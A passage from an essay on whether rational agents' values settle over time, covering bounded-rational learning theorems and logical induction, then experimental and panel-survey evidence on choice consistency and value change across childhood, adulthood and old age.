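Suppose the agent can take a known sum or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The sum alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent cannot predict the digits. One hypothesis recommends taking the sum and promises exactly that amount. Its promises always come true, so no test can count against it, and from some point on the agent's estimate must be at least as high as the sum. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. Since the bet pays 0.5 on average, the tests favour this hypothesis, and the agent's estimate must eventually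 be at least 0.49 in every round. The same holds for 0.499 and any other promise below 0.5.

The agent's estimates must therefore reach about 0.5 when the sum is 0.3 and 0.7 when the sum is 0.7, for an average of 0.6. By the first condition, its earnings must also average 0.6. Always betting would earn it 0.5, and so would always taking the sum. To earn 0.6, it must bet when the sum is low and take the sum when it is high, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. An expected utility maximizer who gave each digit an even chance of being 1 would choose the same way, but this agent may start with any opinion about the digits, or none.

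The vanishing share of rounds can still contain infinitely many mistakes. A hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 from every bet is far too optimistic, but the agent has to keep testing it forever. If it does so in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it will have run 100 tests in the first 10,000 rounds (1%) and 1,000 in the first million (0.1%).

Similarly, an agent that can always guarantee itself some amount learns to earn at least that much on average, so a trader cannot take a penny from it in every round forever. But the trader might take a penny in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. He would have £10 after a million rounds, and his winnings would grow without limit while the agent's average loss per round approached zero.

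Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a problem in which a perfect reasoner can't choose the option it knows to be best. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this very problem, picks the first option, and otherwise pays nothing. An agent that follows a fixed program and knows all its consequences knows which option it will pick, and in either case the other option would have been better. A bounded agent learns to take the 0.5, because the hypothesis that recommends this option always predicts its payoff correctly. Expected utility theory has trouble with this problem even when the agent has finished thinking, so the trouble doesn't come from the agent's development.

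However, the agent in this theory learns only how much reward each option gives. The environment supplies each reward as a number, so the agent doesn't have to work out how much it values what it got. The woman choosing between nursing and carpentry has no such number. The agent also aims only for the highest reward in the present round, whereas her choice matters in large part because of how it will affect later ones.

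Logical induction also leaves out values. A logical inductor learns to trust its later beliefs more than its present ones, which makes sense because more proofs will have appeared by then. Fernando, at forty, expects to care more about his children's inheritance when he retires, but he has no similar reason to defer to the values he will have then.

### Settling each question and settling all of them

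For each mathematical statement, there is a date after which a logical inductor's price stays within a cent of its final value, but there may be no single date that works for all statements. Suppose the price of the nth statement on a list settles on day 2n. Every price eventually settles, but on day 1,000 every statement after the 500th is still open, and on day 1,000,000 every statement after the 500,000th is. Garrabrant and colleagues write that refining one's beliefs about logic "can never be entirely finished".

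A defender of the weak thesis can reply that an open question need not cause trouble, because a reasoner can learn from similar questions that have been settled. Suppose a program quickly writes down one true statement a day, each of which will take years to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor learns to trust the program, and eventually gives each new statement a probability close to 1 on the day it is written. They compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. If a series of statements has no pattern that the reasoner could find, it learns how often such statements are true, and gives "the nth digit of π is a 7" a probability of about 10%.

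This is a good reply for questions that resemble old ones. But a logical inductor only ever considers statements in a formal language that its designers fixed at the start. It considers more of these statements over time, which looks a little like awareness growth, but it never acquires a new predicate of the sort Devereaux and Koppl describe. The theorems therefore don't cover the art collector, who had to replace the categories he had used to frame his values.

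A commenter on Salamon's *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* thought that a mind might become orderly only one area at a time, and applies a similar distinction to preferences. For any local set of concepts, the commenter writes, "as long as it isn't revised, you tend toward VNMness", meaning towards expected utility maximization. Yet at any given time the same mind might look quite unlike an expected utility maximizer in what it cares about most.

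### How many considerations are still open

Suppose a new consideration reaches an agent every 5 periods, and the agent takes 10 periods to settle how much each one matters. The agent then always has 10/5 = 2 unsettled considerations. In queueing theory, the average number waiting is likewise the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one takes. Changing these figures shows how the weak and strong theses differ.

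| New considerations | Periods to settle each one | Number open |
|---|---|---|
| One every 5 periods | 10 | 2, for ever |
| One every 5 periods | 10 at first, falling towards 0 with practice | Falls towards 0 |
| At gaps of 5, 10, 20, 40 and so on | 10 | Falls towards 0 on average |
| One every 5 periods until period 100, then none | 10 | 0 from period 110 |
| One every 5 periods | 10 for the first, 11 for the next, then 12 and so on | Grows without limit |

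In all five cases, the agent eventually settles each consideration. The number of open considerations can fall towards zero even if new ones never stop arriving. When the gap between arrivals reaches 640 periods, the agent has an open consideration less than 2% of the time.

So the two theses differ over rates. The weak thesis, in the modest form that allows for occasional surprises, holds only if considerations arrive less often as an agent gets older, or if the agent gets quicker at settling them. The strong thesis holds only if the number of open considerations stays well above zero. In *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, Ammann bets that ontological crises are common, and infers that a theory of agents should treat openness to them as fundamental, not as a "special case". But frequency alone doesn't justify this, because an agent that settles each crisis quickly will seldom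 have one open.

However, a count of open considerations may understate how much they matter. After 5,000 periods, the agent in the first row has met 1,000 considerations and settled 998, so an observer who picked one at random would almost never find it open. But if the agent spends half its time thinking about the other two, expected utility theory will be of little use in describing half of what it does.

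### When a learner should not settle

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Many of its standard problems have a best way of behaving, and a program that has found it can stop learning. In continual reinforcement learning, by contrast, the best agents never stop adapting. A common rule for learning what an option is worth shows why an agent might do better not to settle:

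new estimate = old estimate + a × (reward − old estimate).

If a is 1 on the first trial, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on, the estimate is the plain average of all rewards so far, so each new reward has less influence on it. If a stays at 0.1, recent rewards always count most.

Suppose an option pays nothing for 900 rounds and then pays 1 every round. After another 100 rounds, the plain average is only 0.1, while the estimate that favours recent rewards is above 0.99. But the plain average does better if the option pays 1 or 0 on the flip of a fair coin each round. After 1,000 rounds it is typically within about 0.02 of the correct value of 0.5, while the other estimate is typically off by about 0.1, however many rounds are played.

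An agent that settles therefore does better in a steady world and worse in a changing one. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent faces a similar choice about how often to test its hypotheses. If it tests a hypothesis only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the 100th and 200th tests are 30,000 rounds apart, and the agent may be slow to notice that a bad hypothesis has become a good one.

An agent can have this problem even in a world that never changes, if the world is too large for it to store. A driver who can remember the streets of only one city at a time has to learn the streets afresh each time she moves, even if no city's streets ever change. If the world always contains much more than an agent can represent, the agent should keep adapting all its life.

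This supports the strong thesis less than it may seem to, because a program can adapt forever to changes in what earns it rewards while its aim, to get as much reward as possible, stays the same. It resembles the investor who keeps hearing of new contracts but only ever wants money. Continual learning would support the strong thesis if the agent also had to keep working out what to count as a reward.

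### Infinite time and finite lives

Oesterheld and colleagues' conditions concern averages and totals over an endless series of choices, so an agent that makes one choice a day could choose badly for about 29,000 days, the length of an eighty-year life, and still meet them if it did well enough afterwards. A logical inductor could likewise assign absurd probabilities for as many days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how fast the beliefs improve are poor, and they call their program "ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that Garrabrant and colleagues' theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for various tasks. We therefore can't use these theorems to estimate how quickly a person would settle new considerations, which is the point on which the weak and strong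 theses differ.

They also don't show that people meet the conditions. Oesterheld and colleagues define their standard for rational learners relative to the set of hypotheses the agent is willing to consider, such as all computer programs of up to eight megabytes. The agent doesn't have to test hypotheses outside that set. A man who has never considered living anywhere but his own village could meet the standard without finding out whether he would like the city.

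The theorems affect how to interpret evidence about real people. A logical inductor can be incoherent every day and still be approaching coherence. Similarly, finding that fifty-year-olds choose inconsistently doesn't show that they have stopped getting closer to satisfying the axioms. To find out, a psychologist would have to compare people's choices before and after they gained experience of the options.

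## Experiments on children, adults and experienced choosers

Economists have tried to compare children with adults, and beginners with practised choosers. People tend to choose consistently among ordinary goods fairly early in life, but many adults still violate expected utility theory when they choose between gambles.

### Two kinds of consistency

Suppose a girl picks 3 boxes of juice and 2 bags of crisps from a list that also offers 2 boxes and 4 bags. From another list, she picks 2 boxes and 3 bags over 4 boxes and 2 bags. If she always likes having more, no utility function fits both choices. The first choice implies that she prefers 3 boxes and 2 bags to 2 boxes and 3 bags, because she turned down 2 boxes and 4 bags, which is better than 2 boxes and 3 bags. By the same reasoning, the second choice implies the opposite preference.

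She has broken the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which forbids contradictions like this one and longer ones that run through a chain of choices. *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) explains that economists use GARP because, if a person's choices satisfy it, they all fit a single utility function that rises with the amount of each good.

Expected utility theory requires more than this, above all the independence axiom. Allais's choices between tickets violate it, and so does a simpler pair of choices. Many people choose £30 for certain over an 80% chance of £40, but choose a 20% chance of £40 over a 25% chance of £30. The second choice is the first placed inside a lottery that gives a one-in-four chance of getting to choose and otherwise pays nothing, so the independence axiom requires the same preference in both. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the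 first choice requires u(£30) to be greater than 0.8 × u(£40). The second requires 0.25 × u(£30) to be less than 0.2 × u(£40), which means that u(£30) is less than 0.8 × u(£40). Economists call this pattern the common-ratio effect, because both chances of winning shrink by the same ratio.

Someone who chooses this way may still rank the four gambles consistently. She might like the certain £30 best, then the 80% chance of £40, then the 20% chance of £40 and then the 25% chance of £30. The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, so she maximizes a utility function over gambles, but not an expected utility. *Ever since Allais* (2021) therefore treats whether any utility function fits a set of choices and whether an expected utility function does as separate questions. If a child's choices come to satisfy GARP as she grows up, that shows only that some utility function fits them.

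Both tests assume that a person's preferences stay the same from one choice to the next. Harbaugh and colleagues point out that choices made at different times can't be used to test rationality if preferences have changed in between. Experimenters therefore usually collect all the choices in one sitting and pay out on one of them, picked at random.

### Children

Harbaugh and colleagues tested schoolchildren in Eugene, Oregon, and undergraduates at the start of an economics course. Each participant had a packet of 11 pages, and each page listed between three and seven combinations of crisps and juice. They had to look at each page for 30 seconds before circling their favourite combination. They then went through the packet again and could change their choices. At the end, they took home what they had circled on one of the pages.

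| | Number tested | Average violations of GARP | Share with no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second grade, about 7 years old | 31 | 4.3 | 26% |
| Sixth grade, about 11 | 42 | 2.1 | 62% |
| Undergraduates, about 21 | 55 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Simulated random choices | 10,000 | 8.3 | 2% |

Even the seven-year-olds were far more consistent than chance, and the number of violations halved between seven and eleven but hardly changed after that. Harbaugh and colleagues also estimated how much of her budget a participant wasted when she passed up something that her choices had revealed she preferred. This loss changed little with age. It averaged about 7% for the seven-year-olds, 4% for the eleven-year-olds and 6% for the undergraduates, compared with 25% for random choices.

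Harbaugh and colleagues conclude that if assuming utility maximization is useful for adults, it is useful for children too, at least for simple choices among goods. They don't extend this to choices under uncertainty or over time, and they warn that a harder test might show that consistency improves more after age eleven. Results from adults vary widely with the task. They cite one experiment in which 24 of 42 students violated GARP when choosing among eight goods, and another in which only 9% of 142 students did when dividing money between themselves and someone else.

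If consistent choices marked the end of growing up, these results would put that end surprisingly early. But they cover only choices of crisps and juice, and an eleven-year-old has had years of practice with both.

Harbaugh and colleagues had first planned to use graduate students and economics faculty as their adult subjects. Most knew the theory and worried more about embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they wanted. They spent the whole budget on one good because they knew this would guarantee a perfect score. Salamon suggested that people who look like utility maximizers may be imitating a theory they have read about. Some of these subjects did so even though it meant giving up snacks they preferred.

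When they looked at the packet a second time, the seven-year-olds changed two choices each on average, and those who changed more tended to end up with fewer violations. Sixth graders and undergraduates changed fewer choices, and the changes didn't make them more consistent. Harbaugh and colleagues suspect that the older participants who changed their minds had no strong preference to begin with.

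In *The development of consistent decision-making across economic domains*, Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2019) asked children aged 5 to 11 to choose between pairs of toys, pairs of lotteries, and pairs of ways to share things with another person. They found that more consistent choices were associated with children knowing their own preferences better, and that this knowledge grew gradually and at different rates in the three areas. Better logic and better control of attention couldn't fully explain how consistency developed. Psychologists find that between seven and nine, children learn to infer that Ted is older than Jim if Ted is older than Bill and Bill is older than Jim, but a child who can't yet make this inference could still know which toy she likes best.

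This fits the idea that people mature in one area of life at a time. It doesn't show whether the children were discovering what they had liked all along or only then forming a preference, because a six-year-old who can suddenly rank her toys would behave the same way in either case.

### Adults and old age

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran the largest of these experiments on adults. *Who is rational?* (2011), a blog post about the research, says that it covered 1,182 households in the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 decisions. According to Choi and colleagues, a computer drew a budget line at random, and the participant picked a point on it to divide tokens between a red account and a blue one. The account that paid out was chosen at random.

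The decisions involve risk, but the consistency score does not measure how well they fit expected utility theory. A cautious participant who always put the same number of tokens in each account would get a perfect score, and so would a bold one who always put everything in the cheaper account.

Consistency varied widely, both between social groups and within them. A participant whose consistency score was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, and differences in income, education and family structure didn't explain this. According to the money pump argument, inconsistent choosers lose money, and this is the most direct sign of that outside philosophers' examples. But it is only a correlation, because the Dutch participants weren't making the repeated trades that the argument describes, and those who chose carefully in the experiment may also have managed their money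 carefully.

In the 2011 version of the paper, Choi and colleagues report that younger participants were more consistent than older ones. So the improvement that Harbaugh and colleagues found in childhood doesn't continue through adulthood, and may reverse.

Research on old age supports the same conclusion. In *Like cognitive function, decision making across the life span shows profound age-related changes*, Tymula, Belmaker and colleagues (2013) measured people's attitudes to gains and losses and how consistently they chose. Yale Daily News reported that the study recruited 135 healthy people, and that those aged 65 to 90 chose less consistently than younger adults. The oldest group was also more cautious about gains and more willing to gamble to avoid losses. *Gambling and Aging*, a review of research on older gamblers, reports that people aged 65 to 90 earned 39% less from their decisions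 than those aged 21 to 25, and 37% less than those aged 30 to 50. Inconsistency may not explain all of this gap, since a person who is consistently very cautious will also earn less on average.

None of these experiments followed the same people as they aged. Someone who was eighty in 2013 grew up in the 1930s and 1940s and probably had less schooling than someone who was twenty-five, so the gap may be partly generational. Tymula's team said in an interview, *Cognitive Function and Decision Making*, that ideally they would follow a very large sample of people throughout their lives.

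If the decline is real, its cause matters for both theses. In another experiment, Brocas and colleagues had younger and older adults choose among combinations of two or three goods. The older adults were about as consistent as the younger ones with two goods but less consistent with three. People with better working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind at once, were more consistent. The older adults also relied more on simple rules, which helped them stay consistent with two goods. For example, someone who always takes as much of one good as possible will choose consistently, whatever they think of the other good.

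Consistency seems to rise during childhood, stay roughly level into early adulthood and fall late in life, although no single experiment covers all these ages. The weak thesis therefore overstates the consistency of people of eighty, but the strong thesis doesn't fit the evidence very well either, because the rise and the fall seem to have different causes. Children become consistent as they learn what they like, while old people seem to lose consistency because they can't hold enough options in mind. A man of eighty may know how much he likes tea, biscuits and jam but still choose inconsistently among twenty combinations of them.

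Novelty may contribute to the decline if older people take longer to settle how much a new consideration matters to them. They would then have more considerations unsettled at any time, even if new ones arrived no faster. A 2011 meta-analysis of research on ageing and risky decisions, cited in an article from the Association for Psychological Science, found the largest age differences in tasks that required people to learn about a new environment. But the tasks in such research mostly require people to learn which option, such as a deck of cards, pays best. Someone who is slow to learn that could still decide quickly whether she would enjoy living with her sister.

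### Intelligence

The evidence that cleverer people fit the theory better is mixed. Harbaugh and colleagues had mathematics scores for 37 of their sixth graders. A score two standard deviations higher went with about 25% fewer violations, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few children, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Harbaugh and colleagues still found it striking that eleven-year-olds with below-average scores chose as consistently as university students. Working memory mattered in the experiment on ageing, where the task required people to compare many quantities. Ability may therefore help mainly when the options are complicated, as we would expect if it makes comparisons easier and has little to do with how settled a person's values are.

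### Practice and the Allais problem

The economist Charles Plott proposed that people have coherent preferences but need practice and good incentives to discover which actions best satisfy them. On this view, called the discovered preference hypothesis, people are more coherent than experiments make them look. Someone who makes Allais's choices in her first laboratory session might stop making them after a few weeks of practice.

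The hypothesis resembles the weak thesis, except that experience with a type of decision matters rather than age. A fifty-year-old could be a beginner at choosing pension funds and an expert at choosing wine. Defenders of the strong thesis would have to show that experienced choosers still violate expected utility theory, or that people rarely get enough practice.

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, observe that the discovered preference hypothesis seems to protect expected utility theory from any experimental evidence against it. If violations persist after ten rounds, a defender can always say that people needed twenty. Cubitt and colleagues try to make the hypothesis testable by working out which distortions experiments should contain if it were true, and how to control for them.

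Daniel Kahneman's position on this changed over time. He and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory, the best-known rival to expected utility theory as a description of choice. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) recounts that their original paper treats departures from expected utility theory as mistakes that people would normally correct if they could. Yet Kahneman later rejected Plott's hypothesis, which Sugden considers a similar argument.

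Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006), in *Learning in the Allais Paradox*, tested the effect of practice on choices. Each participant chose between a safer and a riskier gamble in 15 pairs of the common-ratio kind. One group got feedback, so its members could learn from experience as well as from thinking. The other group got no feedback and could learn only from thinking. Choices converged towards expected utility maximization in the group with feedback, and less so in the other. Van de Kuilen and Wakker conclude that irrationalities like the Allais paradox are less pronounced than people often suppose.

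This is the best evidence that practice makes people fit the theory's hardest axiom. But feedback may have taught the participants to think about averages, rather than helped them discover a preference they already had. Someone who would take a certain £30 over one 80% chance of £40 could sensibly prefer the gamble if she were making the choice fifty times and keeping all the winnings. She would win £1,600 on average instead of a certain £1,500, and would have a better than 99% chance of winning at least £1,320. If she then thinks the same way about a gamble she will play only once, her choices will satisfy independence, but her attitude to risk will have changed.

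Feedback may also mislead people. In Allais's version with 100 tickets, only one ticket in the riskier gamble pays nothing. A person who plays it 15 times has an 86% chance of never drawing that ticket (0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86), and may come to ignore it. Someone who draws it on the second try may give it too much weight. Harman (2015) found something similar in repeated versions of the problem. People sometimes gave rare outcomes too much weight and sometimes too little, depending on when they had encountered them, how large the outcomes were and how well each gamble had done so far.

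There is also direct evidence against Plott. *Does Learning Diminish Violations of Independence, Coalescing and Monotonicity?* (2006) reports an experiment that helped people understand the stated probabilities. In some cases, they then made more choices that maximized expected utility. But systematic violations also increased, so the paper warns against assuming that the violations are a passing phase.

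These two results could both be true if beginners choose partly at random. Suppose that, after careful thought, 40 out of 100 people would satisfy independence and the other 60 would make the common-ratio pair of choices, which violates it. At first, people in both groups choose carelessly, so their answers vary widely. As they understand the gambles better, the first group satisfies independence more often and the second group violates it more often. Practice would then make people's choices more stable without making everyone an expected utility maximizer.

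Some people seem to prefer choices that violate expected utility theory. Colin Camerer, an economist who has tested several rivals to the theory, writes that many well-informed participants keep their choices and reject the axioms. He adds that animals violate the theory in the same way as people, which suggests a simple cause, perhaps in perception. If he is right, the violations have little to do with whether an agent has finished forming its values, since unfinished values wouldn't explain why rats violate the independence axiom.

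### Experience in a market

Traders get years of practice, rather than the hour or two typical of a laboratory experiment. John List and Daniel Millimet used a sports card market to test whether trading makes people more consistent in general. They had participants make choices in a separate market, where knowing card prices would not help.

People who took part in the sports card market had nearly three fewer violations of GARP on average. This difference is larger than the one between seven-year-olds and undergraduates in Oregon, although the two experiments may not be strictly comparable. Consistent people might be more likely to become traders, so comparing traders with everyone else would prove little. List and Millimet therefore ran a field experiment, but not everyone complied with it, and they could only estimate upper and lower bounds on the average effect. They conclude that market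 experience contributes significantly to rational choice, and that people also depart from rational choice outside the laboratory.

The result favours the view that pressure from other people makes preferences orderly. Bales expected such pressure to work mainly in situations that an agent meets often, but here the effect carried over to a different market. However, the result concerned only the weaker kind of consistency, and an expert card trader can still make Allais's choices.

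### Surprises in the laboratory

In all these experiments, people understand their options from the start, but a few others surprise them with something new. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025), in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, tested reverse Bayesianism, Karni and Vierø's rule that a discovery should leave the ratios between old probabilities unchanged.

Their earlier working paper describes two of the experiments in detail. In the first, 344 people in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn without being told the proportions of its contents, which were 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190 each. A token was worth 5 cents. The participants estimated the chance of each prize and named the lowest price at which they would sell a draw. The experimenters then brought out a second urn, revealed a new prize of either 15 or 375 tokens, and tipped the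 balls into the first urn. The participants estimated the chances again.

The 15 new balls lowered the true probabilities of the old prizes from 0.40 and 0.60 to 0.32 and 0.48, still in the ratio of 2 to 3. Participants didn't know how many balls there were, but they could work out that the new ones had no effect on this ratio. On average they kept it nearly constant. In one of the four versions of the experiment, the ratio changed by a small but statistically significant amount.

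Only 68 of the 343 people whose ratios the paper reports, about a fifth, kept their ratio exactly the same. The rest moved it up or down, usually not by much, and their errors largely cancelled out, so the rule describes the average better than it describes most individuals. The test was also an easy one for the rule, because nobody could reasonably think that adding balls worth 375 tokens had changed any of the balls worth 80 into balls worth 190. Philosophers who object to reverse Bayesianism have in mind discoveries that cast doubt on the old ratios.

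Becker and colleagues had warned 193 participants that new prizes might turn up, but only 6 of them left any probability for a prize they hadn't seen. After the second urn appeared, 27 did. Some of this was probably careless arithmetic, because 17 of the 151 people in the other group also left some over, although the experimenters had given them no reason to expect another prize. So one surprise led few people to expect another. The warning did affect the price people asked to give up a draw. Before the surprise, those who had heard it asked for about 135 to 138 tokens, and the others asked for about 110. They seem to have hoped that Karni and Vierø's catch-all would be something good. But Becker and colleagues point out that people often demand higher prices for more uncertain gambles when they act as sellers.

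The second experiment gave people more reason to expect surprises. At the University of Warwick, 174 participants each drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns, which held 100 marbles each. (The plan was for 300 participants, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented this.) After every draw, they estimated how many marbles in the urn were of each colour they had seen and how many were of colours they had not seen. When a new colour appeared, they again kept the ratios between their estimates for the old colours roughly constant on average. Many left their old estimates unchanged, which was easy because the screen had a button for repeating them.

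Participants' expectation of further surprises fell as they drew more marbles, though about a third still expected an unseen colour after the thirtieth. Their expectation usually fell further when a new colour turned up, whereas Schipper's birdwatcher would expect more surprises after a discovery if past novelty makes her expect more. The participants seem to have treated colours as a limited stock being used up. That makes sense for an urn of 100 marbles, but it would work poorly in a life in which one discovery leads to others. Starting with an urn of four colours instead of two had no effect on how many surprises people expected from later urns.

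Scores on a reasoning test were unrelated to how closely people followed the rule in either experiment. This suggests that keeping the ratios comes fairly naturally.

The published version of the research adds an exception. People follow reverse Bayesianism when the new world contains parts of the old one, as when someone adds balls to an urn. But if they know that the whole arrangement may have changed, Becker and colleagues find that they eventually abandon their old picture for a completely different one. Schipper, with transformative experiences in mind, proposed a rule of this kind that allows an agent to drop its old probabilities altogether. So reverse Bayesianism seems to describe how people react to additions, while the discoveries that Ammann cares about are often more like replacing the urn.

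Fuchs, Tešić and Hahn (2024) tested a more demanding rule in *Testing the Maximum Entropy Approach to Awareness Growth in Bayesian Epistemology*. It is based on the maximum entropy principle, under which an agent chooses the most even probabilities that fit what it knows. When a new possibility comes up, the agent works out what it would have believed had it known of the possibility from the start, then applies the evidence again.

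In one of their stories, a woman thinks the probability that it rained overnight is low, say 15%, and then finds her lawn wet. If the lawn is almost always wet after rain and rarely wet otherwise, the probability of rain rises to about 78%. Then she learns that her neighbour has bought a sprinkler, which is very unlikely to have come on overnight. On the maximum entropy approach, this alone should change her opinion very little. But if the neighbour says that the sprinkler did come on, the probability of rain should fall to about 19%, because she no longer needs rain to explain the wet grass.

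Fuchs and colleagues recruited 237 people online for their first experiment. Some learned about both causes at the start, and others learned about the second only after judging the first. The researchers report that answers largely agreed with the principle. However, participants got their information in words such as "unlikely" and "often", so the researchers could check the direction and rough size of each change of mind but not whether participants had reached the right number.

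The experiment may also have produced little awareness growth. Everyone already knew of lawn sprinklers, and the story had merely left one out. Becker and colleagues admit that an objectively unforeseeable event is virtually impossible to create in a laboratory, so they use events that participants could not reasonably foresee.

A bigger gap is that these surprises required no new values. The participants in Germany had never seen a ball worth 375 tokens, but they knew at once that it was worth €18.75 and that they preferred it to €9.50. They were like the investor who hears of weather derivatives and only has to find out what they earn. Another of Karni and Vierø's axioms is that a discovery doesn't change how the agent ranks familiar outcomes. An experiment with money can hardly test this, since no new prize would make people prefer 80 tokens to 190.

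One could test whether new experiences change how people value familiar options by asking people aged seven, twenty and sixty to rank ten foods they know, giving them a very different food every day for a month, and then asking them to rank the original ten again. If their rankings changed more than those of people who ate their usual meals, the new food would have altered their values as well as adding an option. Comparing the three age groups would show whether such changes get smaller as people grow up. Harbaugh and colleagues had good reasons not to run this kind of test. They chose crisps and juice because children would eat and drink them quickly, which minimised outside influences.

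## Long-term surveys of how values change in adult life

The experiments on practice and surprise lasted an hour or two, too short to show whether people's values change over the years. In panel surveys, researchers ask the same people the same questions every year or two, sometimes for decades. Ammann treats how often ontological crises occur as an empirical question, and these surveys come closest to counting them, although most of the changes they record are much smaller than a crisis.

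### Lasting changes and passing ones

Suppose a woman agrees in 2008 that ageing parents should live with their grown children, and disagrees in 2010. She may have changed her mind, or her mother may have been staying that week, or she may have ticked the wrong box. Two interviews can't show which. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, use a third interview to compare two models. In the active updating model, each answer is the previous one plus whatever has influenced the person since:

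yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ.

In the settled dispositions model, each answer is a fixed tendency U, which the person had before the survey began, plus a passing influence:

yₜ = U + vₜ.

Say the woman answers 2 on a five-point scale and then 4. If she is updating, the best forecast of her third answer is 4, because the 2 is out of date. If she is settled, both answers are equally good evidence about U, and the best forecast is their average, 3. Leaving out two terms that adjust for the sample average and for how predictable people are, Kiley and Vaisey estimate the weight φ in

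forecast = φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer.

A φ of 0.5 fits settled dispositions, and a φ close to 1 fits updating.

They estimated φ for 183 items in the General Social Survey, which interviewed three panels of American adults three times each between 2006 and 2014. The items covered politics, race, religion, sex and family, along with habits such as going to church. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of the items, about 40%. Most of the estimates lay between 0.5 and 0.6.

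On the question of whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first and second interviews. That could happen without anyone changing their mind, if each person had a 6% chance of misstating their view each time. Half of the switchers would then have misstated it in the first interview and half in the second, so about 129 should repeat their second answer in the third, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the difference, 18 people, as the evidence of lasting change, which is less than 1% of the sample. This seems too low, because if some of the 257 had changed their minds for good, only the others would split evenly. The 147 would then consist of 37 lasting changers, still only 1.6% of the sample, and half of the remaining 220 switchers.

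Kiley and Vaisey themselves put the figure below 1% for most items and never above 5%. Even doubled, these figures favour the weak thesis, because they suggest that most adults keep most of their attitudes for at least a few years.

However, they don't show that those attitudes are definite enough for expected utility theory to apply. Someone who has no real opinion and makes up an answer at each interview also fits the settled model, because her answers vary around an unchanging average. Kiley and Vaisey found answers like this to many questions about race and public spending.

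Even if lasting changes are rare on each question, a person can make many of them over a lifetime. Suppose that 1% of adults make a lasting change every two years on each of the 108 items that showed any updating. The average adult would then make about one such change every two years, or 27 in fifty years. Few of these would be crises, since moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a change, and a small number of people might account for most of them.

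### Age

Only 22 of the 108 items showed a consistent difference between age groups. On 14 of these, younger people updated more. For example, people showed no lasting change after age 30 in how liberal or conservative they called themselves. On the other eight, older people updated more. These included whether ageing parents should live with their children and whether suicide is acceptable after bankruptcy. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not form clear opinions on some of these matters until they have to later in life. Ammann's argument from novelty predicts this pattern, but it appeared in only eight of 183 items.

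The youngest people in the survey were 18, so it can't compare adults with children, as the weak thesis does. Attitudes that look settled at 18 may have been changing at 12, or may have come from the child's parents and hardly changed at all.

### Longer panels

A second analysis in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) looked at each panel separately, giving 536 cases. The settled model did better in 71% of these and the updating model in 16%. The updating model did better in all three panels for only three items: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar. A gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it, so the gun result reflects possessions more than values.

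Four years may be too short to notice a slow drift. In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), the sociologist Philipp Lersch examined 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries, using a model that let each person's answers follow their own straight line over time. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that this model did best on 297 of the measures, the settled model on 112, and the updating model on none.

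Most measures showed lasting change, but people moved on average by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. At that rate, someone would take more than 140 years to move one point on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point. The average could hide a few large changes, though. It would also be 0.07 if one person in twenty moved by 1.4 standard deviations in a decade and nobody else moved.

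Edelmann and colleagues think the two sides disagree more about interpretation than about results. They propose asking how much people change instead of whether they do, and measure

share due to change = variance from lasting change / (variance from lasting change + variance from stable differences between people).

They leave passing fluctuations out of both parts. Across 609 items from seven surveys, the share was generally small. It was smaller among American college graduates than among other Americans. They think this may be because college makes people's attitudes firmer.

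A small share is weaker evidence for the weak thesis than it looks. Edelmann and colleagues point out that the stable differences include the effects of everything that happened to people before they joined the panel, at any age. A man who lost his religion at forty and joined the panel at forty-five would count as stable, although he changed as an adult.

Many items in these surveys concern policies or habits, but *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) examined values specifically, using two long German panels. It found that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly. This fits the view that the theory's limits persist but shrink.

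Other evidence suggests that attitudes can still change late in life. If everybody in a panel became one point more tolerant, Kiley and Vaisey's first method would attribute none of the change to updating, because it excludes shifts that everyone shares. Danigelis and his co-authors (2007) measured such shifts by following the average attitudes of people born in the same years. The averages changed significantly among people over 60, often by more than among those aged 18 to 39, and usually towards greater tolerance. Averages can also change because some people die sooner than others, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that attitudes towards minorities or civil liberties are fixed by middle age.

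### Expecting to stay the same

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, give a reason to doubt adults who say their values have settled, as most probably would. They recruited 2,717 people aged 18 to 68, most of them women, through the website of a French television programme. The participants rated the importance of ten values, such as security, success and pleasure. Some then rated the values again as they would have done ten years earlier, and others as they expected to do ten years later.

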